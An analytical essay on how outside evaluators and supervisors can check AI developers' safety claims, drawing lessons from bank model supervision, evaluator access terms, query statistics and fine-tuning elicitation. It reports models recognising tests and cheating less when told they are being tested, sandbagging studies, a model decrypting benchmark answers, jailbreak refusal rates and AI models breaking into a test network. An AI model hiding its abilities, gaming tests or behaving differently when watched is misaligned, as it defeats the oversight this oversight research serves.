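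Anyone who worked through one row by hand could have found this. The validators worked for the bank and could have asked for the spreadsheet, so lack of access doesn't explain the failure. The reporting line doesn't explain it either, at least on paper. But the validators depended on the CIO for data, worked to a timetable that the traders' breach had made urgent, and let a condition of approval lapse. SR 26-2's emphasis on the rigour of a review over its place in the organisation fits this case well.

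The OCC's supervisory powers didn't prevent the failure either, though it had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan. The bank reported both the breach and the new model to the agency, and the Subcommittee criticised the agency for not following up. This is one notorious case, and no comparable report exists on the bad models that validators stopped. But it shows that a separate team with full access can approve a model that a simple check would have ruled out.

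### Default estimates at German banks

A bank has an incentive to underestimate risk because it gains from a low estimate. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016) measured the effect of this incentive in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, an ECB working paper. From 2007, German banks could use their own models to set capital for loans to companies, but they moved their portfolios over gradually, with the supervisor's approval. For several years, a bank's estimated default probabilities could therefore determine its capital for some loans but not for others.

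The economists compared the estimates for individual loans in the central bank's credit register with the defaults that followed. For loans under the new system, actual default rates exceeded the estimates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. In the home-loan example in the previous section, a gap of half a percentage point cut the capital requirement by 38 per cent. The formula for loans to companies is different, but underestimating defaults also lowers the requirement there.

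A recession could produce such a gap even if the bank had estimated honestly, because a bank bases its estimate on an average of good and bad years. The comparison with loans outside the new system therefore matters, because the same recession hit those loans too. Loans made under the new system also had lower risk weights but defaulted more often. Banks charged higher interest on them, which suggests that their lending staff knew the loans were riskier than the official estimates. In the 2022 *Journal of Finance* version, Behn, Haselmann and Vig add that banks understated risk more when they had more to gain from it.

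All of this happened even though validators were in place and supervisors had approved the models. It came to light because German law requires banks to report large loans to the register. The researchers could therefore work without any bank's permission, and no bank could edit the result. However, they needed several years of data on defaults, and an AI supervisor will often lack a comparable record of failures.

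### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI developers have begun to admit outsiders on terms they largely write themselves. Since October 2026, six METR staff have worked in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic announced that their access to internal tools is close to that of its own risk-assessment team. METR will publish its results, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto. METR can disclose when Anthropic redacts something and whether a finding depended on it. It needed this right for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

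A month earlier Anthropic had chosen the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will attack the models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) puts the expected investment at $1 billion or more from each company over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out that Anthropic will fund the work directly, although Anthropic says pooled or government money would be better. It also notes that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

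Anthropic's own standard of independence is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion and could survive losing the evaluation work. Its use of Claude Code is a greater concern, because a report that damaged confidence in Claude would also damage confidence in Accenture's work with it. Accenture may still be good at testing safeguards, especially in the business settings it knows, but its word alone would be weak support for a favourable claim about Claude's alignment.

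The terms differ among OpenAI's four assessors. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI provides computing, devices and desks. OpenAI also approves individual Transluce staff and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report, including evidence that the public may not see. It has authority over the company, but it belongs to the organisation under review, so it is closer to a bank's own risk committee than to a supervisor.

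Apollo Research will publish two reports under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

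This rule matters most for claims about process. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that nobody watched a certain training run. Apollo can publish this if the logs confirm it. If there are no logs, which is quite likely for a run that nobody watched, OpenAI decides whether the public hears what the engineer said. The rule protects the company against gossip and misunderstandings. ECB inspectors also check what bank staff tell them against files, but they can act on what they hear without the bank's confirmation.

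Testimony also depends on whether employees feel safe giving it. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information, and told the Associated Press that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR.

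METR's own assessment at OpenAI concerns misbehaviour during the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. The agreement fixes the run in advance, but METR sets its priorities within that run and can search the records and design new experiments. This gives it a good deal of freedom to check a claim about that run. To check a claim about all OpenAI's runs, METR would have to choose which runs to sample.

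Goodfire, which builds tools for analysing models' internal activity, is closer to a contractor. It will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve the models, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing such an offer is some evidence of independence, but a firm has an unusual reason to stay on good terms with a developer that may want to buy it.

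| | ECB inspectors | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Public authority | METR | Accenture | Their own organisations; OpenAI approves Transluce's staff |
| Money | Compulsory fees from banks | Donations, plus free use of developers' models | Direct funding from Anthropic | Transluce takes no fee but uses OpenAI's computing |
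| Choice of method | Inspectors choose within the scope of the inspection | METR makes its own risk assessment | No agreed standard yet | Assessors choose within an area agreed with OpenAI |
| Security of access | The bank must admit them by law | Depends on Anthropic's consent | Depends on Anthropic's consent | Depends on OpenAI's consent |
| Freedom to publish | Most findings stay confidential | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact | More limited than METR's | Assessors publish; OpenAI can redact and ask for delays |

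METR's main advantage at Anthropic over the assessors at OpenAI is that it can see more without asking. But all the private arrangements leave access insecure. In December, less than three weeks after OpenAI and Apollo announced a pilot, Apollo complained that OpenAI had narrowed it.

### The dispute over the bank comparison

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. It makes the comparison with bank supervisors in one clause. The first of its three steps is embedded evaluators, who would verify that a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei calls this step the key to verifying any commitment to slow down, and asks governments to require it of Anthropic's competitors.

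Gyges replied within days that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic, and called the comparison with a banking regulator a "malicious lie". He raised several separate objections, and some are stronger than others.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR staff would fail the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. That standard is fair, but few people can assess a frontier model, and many of them know one another. A supervisor that excluded everyone with a friend at a developer might have no one left with the necessary skills. Gyges also suggests that METR pay an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public. This would cost little, and outsiders would learn whether the people who write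 the reports have such ties.

Gyges notes that METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free tokens for using their models, which could be worth millions of dollars. Gyges doesn't suspect METR of reselling the tokens. The more realistic worry is that a developer can cut off access to models METR needs for its work.

Gyges then traces some of METR's funding to investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main backers have invested in Anthropic, funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. That programme gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would end up at METR, but admits to having no proof. The financial link is still worth disclosing, because a donor with a stake in Anthropic could lose money if a report damaged the company.

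Gyges also thinks METR is far too small, with about 35 employees against Anthropic's thousands. But six people at Anthropic may be more per employee than the OCC had at JPMorgan in 2012, when 65 on-site examiners covered a bank of roughly 260,000 employees, or about 4,000 each. Those examiners still missed the new VaR model. Six people can investigate a few questions well, but they can't watch everything, so a company shouldn't treat their silence on a subject as approval.

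The objection Gyges ranks last, that Anthropic can remove METR, is the most damaging to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, because a bank can't opt out of supervision. Gyges exaggerates when writing that regulators "will send bank employees to prison", since that takes prosecutors and a court. After the London Whale losses, US prosecutors charged two former JPMorgan employees and later dropped the case. But the bank paid about $920 million to settle with American and British regulators, and METR could never impose anything similar. Amodei's comparison is accurate about where evaluators sit and roughly how much they see, but wrong if it suggests that they have a supervisor's authority.

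METR and Anthropic have addressed parts of the independence problem. METR says its highest priority is accurate and impartial assessment, and its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. It is funded by donations, which should make it easier to stop working with any one developer.

Anthropic says that evaluators do not reduce its responsibility for safety and only make its accountability easier to verify. It also acknowledges that nobody has settled what evaluators should see, how they should report or who should pay them. These are reasonable answers on conflicts of interest and funding, but they don't address the power to remove METR.

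Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse but asks whether the industry should police itself at all, when Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow. Gyges similarly argues that societies mostly leave self-regulation to fields such as film ratings, where government control would threaten free speech. OpenAI's programme gives their worry some support. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly matched Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access, but by November the company was offering something narrower, and nobody outside OpenAI could enforce the pledge. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's willingness to act without compulsion, but concludes that the pledge remains unmet.

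Amodei has since moved towards the critics. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would include both auditing and embedded evaluators, and presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as a start that the company hopes to formalise. Such a law could take away the developer's power to remove an evaluator, but it would not make the evaluator competent or curious, as JPMorgan's examiners showed. Until one exists, assessors can at least disclose what access developers refuse. Transluce has promised to publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. A supervisor should read that part of its report first.

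## Black-box queries

Black-box access is permission to send a model inputs and read its outputs. It is the easiest kind of access for a developer to grant, because every customer already has some form of it. Bank supervisors have a test that also uses only a model's outputs, and they have calculated how often it gives the wrong result.

### Backtesting a bank's trading losses

For backtesting, supervisors use a value-at-risk (VaR) figure that a bank's trading losses should exceed on only one day in a hundred, which is stricter than JPMorgan's one day in twenty. The bank calculates this figure daily, and a day with a larger loss is an exception. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, supervisors count the exceptions over 250 trading days, about a year, and place the bank in a green, amber or red zone, which they can do without reading any of the model's code.

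An accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions a year on average, but some years are luckier than others. If every day has the same chance p of an exception, and the days are independent, the chance of exactly k exceptions is:

C(250, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For an accurate model, p is 0.01, so the chance of a year with no exceptions is 0.99²⁵⁰, or 8.1 per cent. Adding up the chances of zero to four exceptions gives 89.2 per cent, which is how often an accurate model falls in the green zone. If losses exceed a model's estimate twice as often as they should, the same sum is 43.9 per cent. The table follows from the probabilities in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

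| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier | Chance if the true rate is 1% | If it is 2% | If it is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Amber | 5–9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | Under 0.1% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

A model with twice the permitted rate of exceptions therefore passes almost half the time and hardly ever reaches the red zone. If trading results follow a normal distribution, that model understates the correct VaR by about 12 per cent. A second year of data would help only a little. The Committee's rule for larger samples would extend the green zone to eight exceptions, and the model would still pass about a third of the time.

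The Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), which introduced the zones, acknowledges that no single cut-off would catch the bad models without also rejecting many good ones. In the middle zone, a bank's capital requirement should rise unless the bank can show that its model is sound. It might do so by explaining each exception or by breaking the results down by trading unit. An AI supervisor could use the same rule to decide when to go beyond queries. If the outputs were ambiguous, the developer would have to produce records that settle the matter.

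The current standard also counts a day as an exception if a bank cannot produce its VaR or its trading result for that day, so the bank gains nothing by losing the data. An AI supervisor could copy this rule by refusing to count a test as a pass if the developer's systems cut it short.

### Settings that change the result

A backtest compares a bank's forecasts with each day's market results, but an assessor who queries an AI model has to write the questions and judge the answers. What the assessor learns also depends on how the developer has set up the access. Charnock and colleagues discuss several settings that can differ between two assessors who both have "black-box access".

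| Setting | Effect on the evidence |
|---|---|
| Before or after release | Before release, findings can still change the decision to launch. Afterwards, the assessor can test the real product, but users may already have come to harm. |
| Safeguards on or off | With safeguards on, the assessor tests what customers can get from the system. With them off, the assessor tests what the model can do. |
| Chain of thought visible or hidden | Visible reasoning helps an assessor distinguish a refusal or a poor attempt from a real lack of ability. |
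| Rate limits | A cap on queries limits the number of trials, and so how rare a failure the assessor can expect to find. |

Safeguards can hide a model's abilities from an assessor who can only query it. Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names, Fable and Mythos. According to *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. An assessor who asked Fable to attack a network and received a refusal would learn something about the safeguards but almost nothing about the model's skill. Safeguards can also block harmless tests. For the previous version, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the company chose a wide safety margin and expected its classifiers to block some benign requests.

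A supervisor checking a claim about the limits of a model's capabilities should insist that the developer switch off the safeguards. Queries don't show, with safeguards on or off, whether the model being tested is the one customers use, so the supervisor needs separate evidence of that.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose an assessor draws n prompts at random from ordinary use, sends them to the model and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually quote a 95 per cent upper bound, the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5 per cent of the time. To find it, they solve:

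(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, so p is about −ln(0.05) ÷ n. Since −ln(0.05) is 2.996, the upper bound is roughly 3/n.

| Clean random trials | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The top row also applies to banks. Even a year without an exception is not quite enough to show that a VaR model meets its 1 per cent target.

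To support a claim of one failure in a million, an assessor needs about three million trials without a failure. Over 20 business days, that is 150,000 trials a day, which is feasible for short questions if the developer lifts its rate limits, but not for tasks that take hours. One in a million is not an unreasonably strict standard, because a service that answers 100 million requests a day would still fail 100 times a day.

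The bound also depends on several conditions:

- The prompts must resemble real use. Developers hold the best record of that, and privacy rules may stop them from sharing it.
- The trials must be independent. Sending 100 prompts 30,000 times each is not the same as sending three million different prompts, because a failure may depend on the wording.
- The grader must notice every failure. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.
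- The model must behave as it would with a customer.

For some claims, an assessor can come close to meeting these conditions. A developer might claim that its model gives dangerous medical advice in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary conversations. The assessor could test this claim without seeing the model's weights. About 3,000 conversations with no failures would support it, as would about 4,700 with one failure.

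### Searching for failures

Random testing is inefficient when failures cluster in a few topics. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 concerns a certain toxin, and the model gives a dangerous answer to one in 1,000 of those, so the overall failure rate is one in a million. An assessor who samples at random from all prompts needs about three million of them for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure. An assessor who suspects the topic and asks only about the toxin needs about 3,000 for the same chance.

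Red teams are testers who try to make a model fail. They write a prompt, read the reply, change the prompt and try again, or have a program do so. This finds far more failures per query than random sampling does, and each failure proves that the model can fail in that way.

A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. The 3/n bound applies to prompts drawn from a defined population, but a red team devises its prompts using its own imagination and methods. If 3,000 attacks fail, that is good evidence that the same team using the same methods would rarely succeed, but another team might succeed quickly. Criminals also choose their prompts, so the model's failure rate with ordinary customers doesn't show how likely criminals are to succeed.

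The security company Irregular ran into this limit when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on attacks against real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63 per cent of the Easy challenges, 30 per cent of the Medium ones and 39 per cent of the Hard ones, but none in the Elite tier. These results don't show how far the Elite challenges are from the model's reach, because the tiers reflect difficulty for people, which is evidently a poor guide to difficulty for these models. Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did slightly better with each step from Easy to Hard.

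Testers can also miss a capability if they make too few attempts. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had built. AISI reported that it succeeded in three of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 30 per cent, a tester who could make only three attempts would have had a 34 per cent chance of seeing it fail every time.

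One remedy is to measure something more common than complete success. For individual trading desks, bank supervisors check the loss that a desk should exceed on one day in forty as well as the loss it should exceed on one day in a hundred. AISI likewise recorded how many of the 32 steps the model completed, which was 22 on average. A tester who saw three failed attempts each get that far would have good reason not to report that the model can't finish the task. Testers with permission to fine-tune the model can also try to bring out an ability that prompts have missed.

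### A network that two models broke into

AISI has since built harder cyber ranges, which are practice networks for testing attacks. On 1 December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest, Zero Energy, without human help. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off during the tests.

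*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the test. The range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research systems. Each model started on an attacker's computer that was connected to the network but had no login details for it. It had to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator account on the research side. AISI had not planted a way in, and gave the models only the objective. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools.

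*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, though Zorz gives the median time as 15.4 hours. A model with a success rate of 78 per cent would succeed in all 12 runs only 5 per cent of the time, so the true rate under these conditions is probably higher, and the runs were enough to establish the danger. Twelve failures would have been far from ruling out the danger, because the same calculation would have left room for a success rate of up to 22 per cent, which is high enough to be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly.

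The median run cost $168. At that price, the three million clean runs needed to support a claim that the success rate is below one in a million would cost about $500 million.

AISI reports that a mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Nobody was defending the network, AISI had turned off one of Windows' security features for technical reasons, and the range had no cloud services, which most real organisations use. The models might do worse against a defended company, but AISI notes that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guide could improve their performance. The result therefore doesn't measure the odds of a successful attack on a typical firm, but it refutes any claim that these models cannot find their own way through a hardened network. Showing this took queries, time and OpenAI's agreement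 to switch off the safeguards, but not the weights or OpenAI's records.

That agreement was essential because an assessor with an ordinary account would have met Astra's refusals and OpenAI's other safeguards, and might have concluded that Astra was less dangerous than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), compared with 59 per cent for Sol. Astra may be less dangerous as a product, but if someone steals the weights or finds a reliable jailbreak, the range result is the better guide to what could happen.

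### The 2024 argument against relying on queries

Early in 2024, outside audits of closed models relied mostly on queries, along with some published documentation. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that this was not enough. Queries can reveal failures, but a model accepts so many possible inputs that no finite number of queries can guarantee the absence of a failure without further assumptions. Someone who understood the computations inside the model could, at least in principle, also find evidence that a type of failure does not exist.

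This reasoning is sound, and the two AISI ranges illustrate both halves of it, but the qualification "without further assumptions" is important. Random sampling from a known population supplies such an assumption, so 3,000 clean conversations can support a claim about ordinary use. The argument is strongest for capability ceilings and hidden triggers, where the answer can depend on a single unusual prompt.

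Casper and colleagues also objected that an auditor who can only send queries cannot study a model separately from its filters. Later practice has confirmed this problem, but there is a simpler remedy than white-box access. A developer can switch off the filters while still limiting the tester to queries, as OpenAI did for AISI.

They also argued that access to a model's internals lets testers find failures more efficiently. A tester with gradients can calculate which change to a prompt will do the most damage, whereas one with only queries has to guess. In support, Charnock and colleagues cite experiments by Che and colleagues (2025) in which testers with internal access obtained more robust results than queries alone had given. These experiments are stronger evidence than the Charnock paper's endorsement, which is not independent because Stephen Casper co-wrote both that paper and the 2024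 one. Three of the 2024 paper's authors also worked at Apollo Research, an assessor that benefits from wider access.

Casper and colleagues concede in their 2024 paper that some black-box attacks compete well with white-box ones, particularly against language models, and that prompts written by people are among the most effective. This is useful for supervisors checking a safeguard claim, because most criminals who attack a closed model can also only query it. But criminals can reuse the results of white-box work. Casper and colleagues mention attacks that researchers computed from an open model's internals and that then worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2. A supervisor's red team should try these attacks as well as its own.

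Casper and colleagues gave much less attention to the risk that a model would behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, which has since become a central problem. They warned that a developer who knew the tests could adjust the model to pass them. By 2026, the models themselves could often detect that they were being tested.

### Models that recognise a test

The 3/n bound assumes that a model behaves the same way in trials as it does with customers. Suppose it recognises a share r of the trials and behaves perfectly in those. Only the other n × (1 − r) trials are evidence of how it behaves with customers, so the upper bound rises to 3/(n × (1 − r)). With 3,000 clean trials and a recognition rate of 90 per cent, the bound rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100. If the model recognises every trial, no number of clean trials can establish a bound.

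Nobody can yet measure r directly for a frontier model, but researchers have measured a related ability, that of telling tests from real use. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models up to five questions about each transcript to find out whether the model thought it came from a test. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model always scored highest.

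Anyone with an API account can repeat this measurement, so it is practical for assessors. But a model that can identify a test when asked may never do so without being asked, so a score of 0.89 cannot be converted into a value of r.

If the chain of thought is visible, an assessor can also look for remarks about being tested. Li and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that such remarks rose from 20 to 80 per cent over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They treat these counts as a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) supports this with experiments in which every model studied distinguished tests from real use somewhere in its internal layers, whatever it wrote. The same paper recounts that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model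 too often mentioned being tested, a decision that was more useful to readers than a clean report would have been.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment from November which suggests that one new model does behave differently. The experiment gave Claude models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without an opening line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

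| Model | Cheating rate without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The work, which the author calls tentative, took a couple of days and used one wording in one very artificial setting. The two sets of findings are compatible, because Fable 5.1's behaviour barely changed, as Knecht and colleagues would predict, and the difference may be new in Fable 5.2. The 34 per cent could also be too low an estimate of ordinary behaviour, since the model may have been suspicious even without the line. It hardly ever cheated on most of the author's other traps, but it did cheat on a flawed public benchmark task that nobody had designed as a trap.

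Anthropic has measured the effect with interpretability tools, which read a model's activations. Investigators with these tools reviewed transcripts of its automated behaviour tests, and a judge scored them. In 43 per cent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the readings linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes these figures from the model's system card and complains that the card gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behaviour. The complaint is fair, because a reader who knows that awareness affected 43 per cent of the tests, but not whether it made the model look better or worse, cannot correct the results.

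Li and colleagues point out that a model may also behave badly in a test because it believes that nothing in a simulation has consequences. Bad behaviour in a test is then ambiguous too, though a cautious supervisor would still count it against the developer. In the system card it published on 1 September 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. The company attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about model behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. It had already discussed this uncertainty in its August risk report.

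Capability results can also be distorted when a model recognises a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which web research test it was taking and decrypted the answers, which inflated its score. When a developer claims an upper limit on a model's dangerous skills, the worry is instead that the model might recognise a test of those skills and deliberately do badly.

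An assessor who can only query a model can still check how much its behaviour depends on such cues by running each task with and without them, as in the Fable experiment. Detecting a drop as large as Fable 5.2's should take about 30 runs of each version of the task, while a difference as small as Fable 5.1's would take about 2,400. A change in behaviour gives the assessor good grounds to reject a disposition claim that rests on the test results. Finding no change doesn't confirm the claim, because the model may have classified both versions as tests.

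More realistic tests would reduce that doubt but are hard to build from outside. Li and colleagues found that models judged real conversations to be more or less test-like depending on which company's model had written the replies, and that having another model rewrite the last few replies did not remove the difference. They recommend using transcripts from the same family as the model being tested. For an unreleased model, the only such transcripts come from earlier models or the developer's own staff, so even a query-only test may need material from the developer's files.

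## Permission to fine-tune the model

An assessor who can only write prompts can change a model's input but not its weights. A model may be able to solve a problem and still answer every prompt badly, because its earlier training made some other kind of answer more likely. Fine-tuning on correct answers changes the weights so that similar answers become more likely. If the model already has the ability, a little fine-tuning may bring it out, whereas teaching it a new ability usually takes far more data.

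An assessor can fine-tune a model without holding its weights, through interfaces that Charnock and colleagues describe. The assessor uploads example prompts and answers, the developer's servers train a copy of the model on them, and the assessor queries the copy. For reinforcement learning, the assessor uploads problems and a program that grades the attempts. A developer that screens uploads for dangerous material would have to exempt the assessor. The assessor also relies on the developer to run the training, but can easily check that it took place by adding a made-up fact to the examples and asking the copy about it.

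With permission to fine-tune a model, assessors can bring out capabilities it isn't showing, test whether its safeguards survive retraining, or estimate what someone who stole or downloaded its weights could do with it. The same result can mean different things depending on their purpose.

### Bringing out hidden ability

Researchers need models whose hidden ability they already know to test whether fine-tuning reveals it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models that did a task well if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise did it about as badly as a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the good performance without the password.

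On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Using more demonstrations did not make up for poor quality. After fine-tuning on answers from the small model Llama 7B, the locked model performed better than Llama 7B but often far worse than it did with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this result weakens the conclusions of an evaluation of Claude 3, in which Anthropic trained the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

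Reinforcement learning often worked when the researchers had no good demonstrations but could mark the answers. It did much worse on maths when the locked model rarely solved a problem, because there were too few correct attempts to reward.

Locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that hides ability for reasons of its own. In a small experiment, models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues more generally that success on an easily unlocked model is evidence that the model is weak rather than that the method is strong.

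AISI set a harder test, in which the investigators didn't know which models were "sandbagging", meaning concealing ability when tested (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. Another team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models without training any of them, then 80 more hours with permission to train. The table gives the investigators' confidence that each model was sandbagging.

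| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid ability on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hid ability on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The investigators classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, fewer than the 2.5 that coin tosses would average. But fine-tuning changed their view of Cedar. They had called it the only model fit to deploy until they fine-tuned it on one correct demonstration per task and its scores jumped.

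Oak escaped detection because the investigators ran out of time before they could train it on a hacking challenge. They trained it on reasoning and coding tasks instead, which did not improve its hacking. After the game, the researchers tried a hacking demonstration, and Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. This fits the 2024 results of Greenblatt and colleagues, who found that training on one locked subject often unlocked others, but that training on a subject where the model had no hidden ability had little effect. An assessor therefore needs demonstrations of the specific task for which the developer claims a limit on the model's ability. For weapons work, few people can write correct demonstrations, and the demonstrations are themselves dangerous.

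Fine-tuning also produced false alarms. Training on one demonstration raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions by 10 points, although Baobab was not hiding any ability, and a benign reference model gained 10 points on a reasoning test. The procedure may have contributed, because the investigators kept whichever stage of training gave the largest gain, and the best of several noisy scores tends to look like an improvement.

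A supervisor can tolerate such false alarms better when checking a capability ceiling than when checking a claim that the model never hides ability. The best score matters most for the ceiling, and training on the right task recovered the full hidden performance of every sandbagging model. A supervisor checking the claim about hiding, however, could not tell from a 10-point gain alone whether the model had been sandbagging or had simply not been at its best. Taylor and colleagues could not estimate the method's error rate because they had only ten models, including those from a practice round, and one investigating team.

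Taylor and colleagues also found that training models to stop refusing requests did not improve scores and often lowered them. Hofstätter and colleagues had recovered hidden performance that way in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Taylor and colleagues suggest that the results differ because earlier studies often used training examples much closer to the test.

Newer work addresses the shortage of good demonstrations. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* tested whether a supervisor weaker than the model could still get the model to do its best work in maths, science and competitive coding. The paper reports that supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning did so reliably, though neither method was reliable alone. The Decoder, a technology news site, cautions that the tasks were short and that the researchers had trained the model to sandbag, so the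 sandbagging may have been shallower than any that a model developed by itself.

### Whether safeguards survive retraining

A developer may claim that it has removed dangerous knowledge from a model, a process called unlearning. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, a small open model. They took snapshots during the training and added one published model, for a total of 65 models. They subjected each to five attacks that alter the prompt and six that tamper with the model's weights or activations. The table shows scores on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology for the original model and three of the unlearning methods.

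| Model | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing removed | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An assessor limited to prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting worked almost perfectly, but fine-tuning restored most of the knowledge within 16 training steps, using at most 128 examples. TAR resisted fine-tuning much better, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model often had trouble writing fluently.

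New learning is unlikely to explain much of the recovery, even though some of the training text was about biology. A single step on 64 examples is far too little training to teach a subject, yet it raised scores by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

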